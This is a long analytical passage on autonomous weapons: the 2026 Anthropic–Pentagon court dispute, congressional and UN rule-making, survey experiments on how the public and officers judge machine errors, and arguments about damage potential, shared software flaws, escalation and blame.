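The government's argument about authority is the stronger part of its case. Fox News reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. This argument fits the system safety standard, under which a government official accepts the risk and answers for it. A commander also cannot renegotiate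 a contract during a battle.

An official can accept a risk responsibly only after hearing from people who understand it, including suppliers. The carrier crews that the Berkeley researchers studied encouraged warnings by not punishing people whose warnings proved mistaken. If a supplier loses all its defence business after describing a weakness, its competitors have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic went beyond a warning by insisting on a binding term, and the Pentagon could reasonably have responded by buying from someone else, but it went much further by excluding the company from all defence work.

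The contract also added a limit that the department could not remove on its own. Directive 3000.09 would require senior review of most weapons that used Claude to choose targets, but the deputy secretary can waive that review and the department can rewrite the directive. Under "any lawful use," the only limits are the law and policy that the department can change. Anthropic's limit was also weak in practice, because the company could not enforce it technically or see how the military was using Claude.

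On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

A month later an appeals court in Washington, considering a similar order under a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block authorised uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of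 War*.

The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Both lawsuits concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither is likely to settle how reliable a model must be before it chooses targets.

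### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle part of that question by law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into statute. If the bill became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive the process, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements.

The draft also defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specifically. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the targets it selected and the logic it used, which investigators in Zaporizhzhia would have found valuable. A central database would record failures and near misses. Sagan's nuclear cases suggest that such a database could be useful, but only if the services report honestly.

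This would set a legal minimum of human involvement without requiring a person to approve each target. Read strictly, it would still exclude a drone that flies beyond radio contact, since nobody could supervise or stop it. Much would depend on how officials interpreted the wording, because the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The committee assigned checking that the weapons work as expected to the test office whose funding the Pentagon wants to cut.

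The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee relied mainly on a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly introduced other proposals.

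Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. The committee's draft included a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, and Hegseth later proposed his own, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for creating Hegseth's command and wanted it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

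### The UN decision of November 2026

International rules on autonomous weapons are further away. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement that nearly all the others want.

In October 2026 the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed negotiating a treaty on AI weapons, with a draft ready by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries wanted the draft a year earlier. Later that month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

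On 21 November, at a conference in Geneva, the convention's members agreed to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts would have two years to prepare a text but that governments had not decided whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from these two countries kept the members from committing to a treaty. Even if the experts finish on time, the Autonomous Warfare Command should already have been operating for about a year when they present a text.

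## Do people accept machine errors as they accept human ones? Survey experiments

Diplomats now drafting rules on autonomous weapons will hear that the public opposes such weapons. Campaigners argue that this opposition carries legal weight under the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". In a December 2020 Ipsos poll across 28 countries, 62 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). A campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded paid for the poll.

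A question like this cannot show whether people judge machines more strictly than soldiers, because it offers no human alternative. Someone who dislikes all air strikes will also oppose an autonomous one. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly assigned groups different versions of the same story and comparing their answers.

### Threats and alternatives

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, reported two survey experiments with Americans. People were more willing to support developing autonomous weapons if foreign countries or armed groups were also developing them, and more willing to support using them if this would protect American troops.

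Gallup found a similar effect of foreign competition in a survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Thirty-nine per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it, but support rose to 53 per cent if another country was working on them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025).

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey found that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, criticised Horowitz's approach in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). More people will support a weapon if the scenario has it saving American soldiers and leaves out any harm to others. A question with no scenario has the opposite fault, since people may imagine a film robot running out of control. Both results can be true if most people dislike the idea but many would accept it for a large enough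 benefit.

Horowitz's scenarios concerned military advantage, so they leave open how people weigh the machine's mistakes against a human's.

### Varying the risk of hitting civilians

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested this directly. In June 2022 they recruited 999 American adults through an online platform. All read about a UN-backed operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for the first, and a computer program would choose it for the second.

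The mission, the enemy and the village were the same for everyone, and both drones kept UN troops out of danger. The researchers varied only what they told people about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents and, in one group, about whether officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. About 200 people in each group then said which drone the commander should use.

When given no information about risk, 7 per cent of respondents chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as odds ratios, which the table converts to approximate shares. For example, an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds of choosing the drone from 7:93 to about 13:87, which raises the share from 7 to 13 per cent.

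| Stated risk of misidentifying civilians | Chose the autonomous drone | Odds compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 7% | – |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% | 2.0 times |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | About 61% | 10.2 times |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 66% | 1.2 times (could be chance) |

Acceptance is "elastic", a term borrowed from economics, if it rises as the machine's error rate falls relative to the human's. Here acceptance seems to rise mostly in one step. Nearly half the respondents appear to switch when the machine goes from equally accurate to slightly more accurate, and a further improvement persuades few others.

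When the error rates were equal, some 87 per cent of people chose the drone with a human pilot. About half would have chosen each drone if they had judged only by mistakes, so there is clearly an aversion to the autonomous one. Many of them must have had only a mild preference, because a modest difference in risk outweighed it. Even people who wanted neither drone had to choose one, so a slight preference counted as much as a firm conviction. But the third who kept the human pilot when he was much more likely to kill civilians either did not take in or believe the figures, or would accept more civilian deaths to keep a person in charge.

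People who are told that an autonomous drone and a piloted one are equally likely to misidentify a target may well not believe it. In a separate survey of 300 Americans who received no risk figures, respondents put the chance of misidentification at around 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But even those who thought the risks roughly equal tended to prefer the piloted drone, so the expectation of more mistakes does not fully explain the aversion to autonomous drones.

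### Responsibility and dignity

Two common objections to autonomous weapons would apply no matter how accurate the weapons became. One is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. The other is that being killed by an algorithm violates human dignity.

Rosendorf and colleagues found little sign that responsibility affected people's choices. When they told one group that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, support for the autonomous drone did not rise significantly. A repeat with a larger sample gave the same result. In a survey of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but these respondents were no less likely than others to choose it.

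A month later, the researchers questioned 836 of the original respondents again about dignity, asking, for example, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People with stronger concerns of this kind were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link disappeared in the groups where the machine was more accurate. In the larger sample, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a program and being killed by a human, although 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing.

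This is in tension with the reasons opponents give pollsters. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 66 per cent of opponents said that such weapons would cross a moral line, and only 42 per cent worried about technical failures. Perhaps people state a principle when nothing is at stake but compromise on it when doing so would mean fewer deaths. But the experiment also presented two risk figures side by side, which made accuracy the obvious basis for choosing.

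### Officers and cadets

Officers' views matter more than the public's in one respect, because officers will decide whether to switch the weapon on. An early survey suggested that they might be harder to persuade. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most.

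*AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) describes the results of Paul Lushenko's October 2023 survey of senior officers, most aged 36 to 55, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the AI's precision, its independence from human control, the number of civilians killed and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust in the technology, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

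Officers' trust rose modestly with precision, from an average of 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for a maximally precise one, a difference of less than half a step on the original five-point scale. They also trusted AI more if a human kept some control, and more for collecting intelligence than for strikes.

Officers and the public therefore agree that accuracy matters, but they seem to differ on outside conditions. International regulation raised officers' trust, whereas Lushenko cites earlier research in which it made no difference to public support. Competition affected public support in Horowitz's experiment and Gallup's poll, but Lushenko does not list it among the factors that shape officers' trust. These findings compare officers' trust with public support, however, and a person can distrust a weapon and still want it because a rival has one. Lushenko had already warned,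 in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers may endorse weapons they do not trust. An official's signature accepting a risk is therefore poor evidence that the official expects the weapon to work.

Two recent studies measured decisions instead of opinions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

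| How often people changed their answer | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from an algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Neither group treated the machine very differently from the human. The cadets, unlike the public, paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. The researchers think military education may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take any advice. The groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later.

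The other study, *Black Box Warfare*, gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real AI system for recommending targets. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, they were reluctant to rely on the system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but explanations of its recommendations reduced their reluctance. This is the opposite of the automation bias that Hawley found among Patriot crews, but the Israeli participants were in no danger. They also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than they would be during a war.

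### Blame after an accident

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. They examined both how people choose a weapon beforehand and how they judge those who used it after it has killed someone by mistake. The experiments varied how the work was divided between human and machine. People blamed a drone's operator less for mistakenly killing civilians when the machine was more autonomous.

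In the same experiments, autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. That conflicts with the estimates of 55 and 37 per cent in the Nigerian scenario. One possible reason is that those respondents had to rate the two drones together, which invites a contrast that people might not draw when rating only one.

Blaming the operator less is reasonable if the operator did less, but it matters where the rest of the blame goes. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies of humans and machines acting together. People blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and did not blame machines more or less than humans for the same conduct. But blaming one made them blame the other less. If this holds in war, people will blame a machine for some of what they would have blamed on an officer, and a navy cannot remove a machine from command as it can an officer.

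Research on civilian accidents suggests that people may even blame machines more than humans when they know little about what happened. In an experiment with 2,647 people, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, found that participants blamed self-driving vehicles more than human drivers when the description left out the details of the accident. Judgements depended heavily on whether the driver or vehicle had acted intentionally and on how much effort had gone into preventing the crash. Details of military accidents are also often missing, at least at first.

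These findings give commanders mixed incentives. A more autonomous weapon may shield its operator from blame, but the public may turn against the weapon itself. None of the three studies followed a real military accident, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

### From vignettes to real weapons

The clearest result is that support jumps when the machine is slightly more accurate, but this depends on information that no real voter or commander has. Suppose human crews hit the wrong target in 12 per cent of strikes and an autonomous drone does so in 10 per cent. Investigators would need to establish what happened in roughly 3,800 strikes of each kind to detect that difference reliably, and they struggled to do so for a single strike in Zaporizhzhia. The difference would also change with the terrain, the enemy and the next software update.

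People will often learn about a weapon's accuracy from news of its accidents. Rosendorf and colleagues note evidence from psychology that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, and that seeing an algorithm err can make them averse to it. An autonomous drone could therefore lose public support after one widely reported mistake, even if it errs less often than a human-operated one. This weakens the researchers' prediction that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove more discriminating than human-operated ones, because the public would also have to know and believe that they were.

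Most of the experiments also surveyed Americans. *Mind over Metal* (2026), by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann, is an important exception, with respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to their institute's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The second result counts against the reasonable suspicion that the Boko Haram story had made people unusually willing to approve a strike. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

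Polls suggest that baseline support for autonomous weapons varies considerably between countries. In an Ipsos survey of 26 countries, support was 50 per cent in India, 36 per cent in Brazil, 32 per cent in China, 26 per cent in South Africa and 24 per cent in the United States (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of*). But none of these experiments asked people in Nigeria, where the hypothetical village was set, or in Ukraine, where the drones are in actual use. Americans choosing between two drones are deciding how much risk other people should bear, and those people might accept a different level of risk.

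These studies also do not show that public opinion affects what armed forces deploy. In the Gallup poll of spring 2025, more Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons than supported it, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to adopt military AI faster. Public anger could still matter after a disaster, as it did in West Germany when the Starfighters were crashing, though voters there could count the crashes themselves.

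## Does autonomy change the risk? The arguments tested

In the survey experiment set in Nigeria, most people chose the autonomous drone once it was slightly less likely than the piloted one to hit civilians. Many defenders of autonomous weapons reason the same way. They argue that armies still use soldiers even though soldiers have always killed the wrong people by mistake, so a machine's errors should not be held to a stricter standard. If a machine makes fewer such mistakes, they say, an army that refuses to use it is choosing to kill more people by accident.

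### How often people get it wrong

The record of human judgement in recent wars makes this argument hard to dismiss. CNA (2018), an American research centre that studies military operations, found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which soldiers hit what they aimed at but had mistaken civilians for fighters. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar Province saw a group who seemed to be digging on a ridge near a position the enemy had attacked from before. The soldiers took them for men because nobody wore a headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack on the group killed one girl and wounded four.

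Soldiers also hit their own side, and friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties (17 per cent) in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. At UN talks in 2017, one observer worried that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent attacker was mentally ill. CNA answered that US soldiers in Afghanistan had several times killed people who seemed threatening but turned out to be mentally ill or impaired.

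A fair test therefore compares a weapon with the people it would replace, not with an ideal soldier. CNA recommends that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. If autonomous weapons do so less often, using them might even count as one of the precautions the laws of war require.

But the number of mistakes also depends on how often an army attacks, and it may attack more often with a cheap weapon that risks no crew. Suppose human crews make mistakes in 2 per cent of 1,000 strikes, which gives 20 mistakes. An autonomous weapon that errs in 1 per cent of strikes will make 50 mistakes if the army uses it 5,000 times.

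### Safeguards before the final decision

CNA's analysts also argue that a person at the trigger is not the main protection for civilians. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan watched villages to learn what normal life looked like, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery or bombs less. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent harm to missions and no rise in friendly casualties.

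In Afghanistan, the precision of drones did not make up for poor preparation. Drones caused incidents with civilian casualties at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, although their cameras and small warheads should have made them safer. CNA blames complicated chains of command and poor information sharing. In February 2010, analysts watching drone video of a convoy in Uruzgan reported that there were children in it. The drone's crew received the report, but the ground troops who had to decide whether to attack never heard about the children. Helicopters fired on the convoy and caused 23 civilian casualties.

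This is good evidence for better planning, but it does not show that the last human decision is unnecessary. In Uruzgan the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested women. Scharre quotes a similar case from the 1999 air war over Serbia, in which an F-15E crew were steering a weapon towards a reported radar when the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer diverted the weapon into an empty field. The crew's headquarters had supplied the coordinates, so a late human check made up for a failure in planning. An autonomous weapon would have had only its own software to catch the mistake.

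### Damage potential

Scharre accepts that people make mistakes and that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than they do. His objection concerns the harm a malfunctioning system can do before someone corrects it, which he calls "damage potential". For a weapon, this depends on how dangerous its warhead and its surroundings are, how long it takes a person to intervene, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

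He illustrates the idea with four weapons for attacking radars. HARM is an American homing missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar. Harpy is a loitering munition, which circles over a wide area until it finds a radar and then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical armed drones that can return to base. In the example, all four have the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones.

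| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong targets one weapon could hit | How people could limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile (HARM) | About 4.5 minutes | One | Fire no more missiles |
| Loitering munition (Harpy) | Over 2.5 hours | One | Launch no more, though those in the air may be beyond recall |
| Drone whose operator approves each target | 8 to 24 hours | One for each mistaken approval | Refuse the next target |
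| Fully autonomous drone | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | Nothing until it returns or runs out |

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a friendly radar comes into the seeker's view on average once every ten hours of flight, and no enemy radar appears. The homing missile then has less than a 1 per cent chance of hitting a friendly radar, and the loitering munition has about a 22 per cent chance. An autonomous drone with four missiles would hit about two friendly radars in a 24-hour flight, even though the seeker is equally bad in all three weapons. The real gap would probably be wider, because the homing missile searches a much smaller area.

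The people who launch these weapons also know different things about their targets. A pilot who fires a homing missile can consider whether the target radar stands in a crowded neighbourhood, but an officer who launches a loitering munition can only judge whether attacking radars in the area as a whole is acceptable.

The Patriot accidents showed that a human operator does not always prevent the first mistake. Scharre argues that people at least stopped those accidents from growing into mass friendly fire. That is probably true, but a Patriot still killed another pilot ten days after the first shootdown. An operator's power to stop a weapon reduces its damage potential only if the operator realises that something is wrong.

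People and software can also check each other. In the American C-RAM system, which protects bases against rockets and mortar shells, the software blocks fire into zones around friendly aircraft, and a person confirms each target. This is safer than relying on either alone, but the person needs enough time to look at the target and press a button.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

The danger grows when many weapons run the same software. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. According to Scharre, testing had not revealed the problem. A military therefore has to consider how much damage all the weapons of the same type in use at one time could do together.

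If an army launches 1,000 autonomous weapons in one operation, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, there will be one wrong attack on average. That average is the same whether the errors are independent or all come from one flaw, but the range of possible outcomes is very different.

If the errors are independent, their number closely follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The chance of exactly *k* errors is about e⁻¹/*k*!, and summing this for ten or more errors gives about 1 in 9 million. If instead all 1,000 weapons share a flaw that appears only under a particular condition, such as an unusual kind of haze, and that condition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising, then either every weapon attacks the wrong target or none does. The last column of the table shows a mixed force of ten designs with 100 weapons each, where every design has its own flaw.

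| | Independent errors | One shared flaw | Ten designs, each with its own flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | 37% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Most wrong attacks from a single flaw | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |

Someone who cares only about the average number of deaths could call these forces equally acceptable. Each person in the area also faces the same risk from all three. But the harm to an army or a country can grow faster than the number of errors. An army can recover from one attack on its own vehicles, but 1,000 in an hour could make it lose the war. If the victims belonged to a neutral country, the attacks could start another war.

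A shared flaw is also harder to discover. After 100 operations with independent errors, the army would have seen about 100 wrong attacks and could study them. With one shared flaw, it would have had a 90 per cent chance of seeing none, and commanders would naturally conclude that the weapon was safe.

Human errors are not fully independent either. Soldiers share training, orders and faulty intelligence, and Patriot crews shared a habit of trusting the computer, though Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make exactly the same mistake. Semi-autonomous weapons can also share software flaws. But autonomy removes the varied group of people between the software and its targets, some of whom would probably notice that something was wrong.

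Mixing designs limits the worst case but raises the chance of a fairly large accident, since any of ten flaws could cause one. It is also more expensive to test and maintain ten weapons instead of one. The protection may also be weaker than it looks if the developers trained all ten on the same images.

Staged use can help more. Suppose the army sends ten weapons first and checks what they hit before it launches the other 990. If a shared flaw is active, the first ten attack wrongly and the rest stay on the ground, so the average number of wrong attacks falls from 1 to 0.01. If errors are independent, staging makes little difference, because ten good results are almost no help in predicting what the next 990 weapons will do. Staging works only if someone can see what the first weapons hit and if conditions stay the same for the rest.

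### Enemies who look for the flaw

An enemy may change those conditions on purpose, for example by saving a new decoy for the main attack. Operators of nuclear power plants and airliners do not normally have to plan for an opponent who studies their system every day. Scharre lists methods an enemy could use, including hacking, false signals and "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a weapon's predictable reactions. The 1 in 1,000 chance in the example above holds only while the triggering condition arises by accident, because an enemy who discovers the condition can create it whenever it is useful.

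Military software may contain many errors, and an attacker may need to find only one. The software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, according to figures that Scharre cites, though rigorous testing has reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which would mean at least 2,000 errors even at the lowest rate, although most would be harmless.

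Learned models also make mistakes that people would not think to test for. In a 2015 experiment, image-recognition networks were more than 99.6 per cent confident that they saw animals and other objects in patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Newer models are much better at recognising images, but a tester still cannot assume that the same things will confuse a model and a person.

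Defenders of autonomy can reply that people also fall for decoys and false radio messages. Developers can also send a correction to every weapon at once, while retraining thousands of soldiers takes months, but this advantage applies only after somebody has worked out what the enemy did. And a soldier who receives coordinates for an air strike on their own base will probably question them, whereas a weapon will flag them only if a programmer thought of that case.

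Cutting a weapon's radio link would close one route for hackers. Scharre thinks this is usually not worth it, because malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and without the link nobody can recall the weapon. A timer or area limit that doesn't depend on the sensors is a safer precaution, because it still works if an enemy fools the sensors.

### Who bears the risk

Autonomous weapons can keep an army's own soldiers out of danger, but they may shift the risk to someone else. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, CNA analyst Lewis (2018) compares two ethical standards. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a weapon must distinguish civilians from fighters perfectly, because people can expect soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis objects that real soldiers do target civilians by mistake.

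Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller start instead from risks that society already tolerates. Medicines have side effects, and a properly built bridge can still collapse in conditions worse than its designers had to allow for. But they consider it unethical for an army to protect itself by shifting danger onto the civilians it fights among. On their view, an autonomous weapon must put civilians in no more danger than a human soldier would.

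The standard is strict enough to forbid some changes that would reduce total deaths. Suppose an army replaces some of its troops with machines, which saves ten soldiers but kills two more civilians. Simpson and Müller's argument would forbid the change, even though eight fewer people die. Perrow's ranking of victims, which gives weight to consent, supports the same conclusion. Someone could object that conscripts never agreed to the danger either, or that every life should count equally, and measuring error rates cannot settle that disagreement.

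Armies shifted risk in this way long before autonomy, for example by bombing from heights that enemy guns could not reach. Machines could also shift it back. The soldiers in Kunar attacked the girls because they expected to be attacked. A machine has no life to protect, so commanders could order it to hold fire until someone shot at it.

The drone record in Afghanistan is a reason for doubt, since removing the crew from danger did not by itself produce this restraint. Drones often supported ground troops who were still at risk, as in Uruzgan, and the pressure to fire early remained. A machine's ability to hold fire would benefit civilians only if commanders were willing to lose the machine and no nearby soldiers depended on it.

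### Crises at machine speed

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Official investigators blamed an automated program that sold a large number of shares unusually fast and set off rapid trading by other programs. Prosecutors later also accused a London trader of manipulating the market. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Scharre fears a similar chain of reactions between opposing weapons, and points out that no outside authority can stop it in a war. UNIDIR lists such a "flash war" among the possible failures of autonomous weapons.

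Such a chain could begin if an army sent a reusable autonomous drone to patrol a tense border. It would not send a single-use loitering munition merely to keep watch, because launching one amounts to a decision to attack. If the patrolling drone then fired on a foreign air defence radar, it might hit a valid military target but set off a war without anyone having decided to start one.

Horowitz considers how this danger could extend to nuclear weapons. Leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours might let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning. He also gives reasons to doubt this: leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, nuclear planners already allow for sudden defeat, and faster detection of missiles could give leaders more time to think. He expects the temptation to be greatest in countries that doubt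 their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

The evidence on escalation is weaker than the evidence on damage potential. Neither Scharre nor Horowitz gives a case in which autonomous weapons escalated a crisis, and the stock market is an imperfect comparison because a missile takes much longer to arrive than a share order. The drone wargames even suggest that countries react more mildly to losing a machine than to losing a crew, though this is little reassurance if the machine has just killed another country's crew.

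The country that launched the drone would also have to persuade its rival that the attack was a software error, which is hard to prove. Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the one that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid misunderstandings at sea. Governments would share information about where they use such systems, which could make an explanation more believable. He expects this to work best in peacetime.

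### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that operators of automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In doing so they protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. If Elish is right, keeping a person in charge of a weapon could make its risks look better controlled than they are.

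One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so steeply that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action set off the alarm. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type because of icing.

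In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was disabled.

Lewis sees no special problem of responsibility for the limited AI that armies use. Investigators can follow the chain of command as they would after an accident with a guided bomb, and hold commanders responsible for faults they could have anticipated. This answers the legal question better than it answers Elish's point about whom the public and the press actually blame. It also leaves open what should happen after a fault that nobody could have anticipated, the kind that most concerned Perrow. UNIDIR adds that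 accidents still happen in complex systems where responsibility is clear.

The military evidence only partly supports Elish's argument. An Army board wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer, but the *Vincennes* inquiry led to no lasting punishment, and in surveys people blamed operators less as weapons became more autonomous. Elish's own exception, the Therac-25, helps explain the difference. This radiation machine gave cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could not have seen the fault, and the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry.

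Scapegoating is therefore most likely with a supervised weapon, whose operator has a stop button and a few seconds to use it. If a drone is out of contact, the blame is more likely to fall on whoever launched it. Blaming the operator is also more dangerous when weapons share software, because replacing the operator leaves the same flaw in every other copy.

### Caution, competition and hype

Commanders who may lose troops, and perhaps their careers, have good reason not to use a weapon they doubt. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to institutions, arguing that militaries want systems that work and that a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work. He cites research from about a decade ago in which soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when their capabilities were identical.

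Too much distrust also does harm. Horowitz uses the term "trust gap" for cases where people think a technology is worse than it is. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones, although the newer designs were already mature. The delay in adopting them probably made the Union army less effective.

In Horowitz's account, a new technology often goes through an early period of hype, when people trust it more than its performance justifies. After disappointments they trust it too little, and only with experience do their expectations match its abilities. He thinks the greatest danger comes when a system is impressive enough for armies to deploy but still has serious reliability problems. He and Lauren Kahn also found that people with little knowledge of AI tended to be overconfident in it.

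Competition makes deployment at this stage more likely, because officials who fear that a rival will deploy first have a reason to accept weaker evidence. The US strategy of January 2026, which warns against moving too slowly, is an example of this pressure. The three stages are a rough model. Horowitz developed it for nuclear stability and notes that some technologies skip the hype. People in the same military can also be at different stages, so a minister may be enthusiastic about a weapon that its crews distrust.

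Officials under pressure may sincerely believe their low estimates of risk. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Scharre notes that NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer. Small probabilities are also easy to misread. A 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft would lead to about 100 attacks over a million encounters.

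Military need can justify some of this risk. In 2016, Scharre thought it did for supervised defences against missiles and rockets, which more than 30 countries already had, because a large attack could overwhelm human operators. He was less convinced by fully autonomous attack weapons, since a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a jam-resistant radio. The war in Ukraine has since shown that jamming gives armies a strong incentive to use weapons that work without a radio link. Scharre found the case weakest for weapons that target people, because attackers on foot are slow enough for a human to make the decision.

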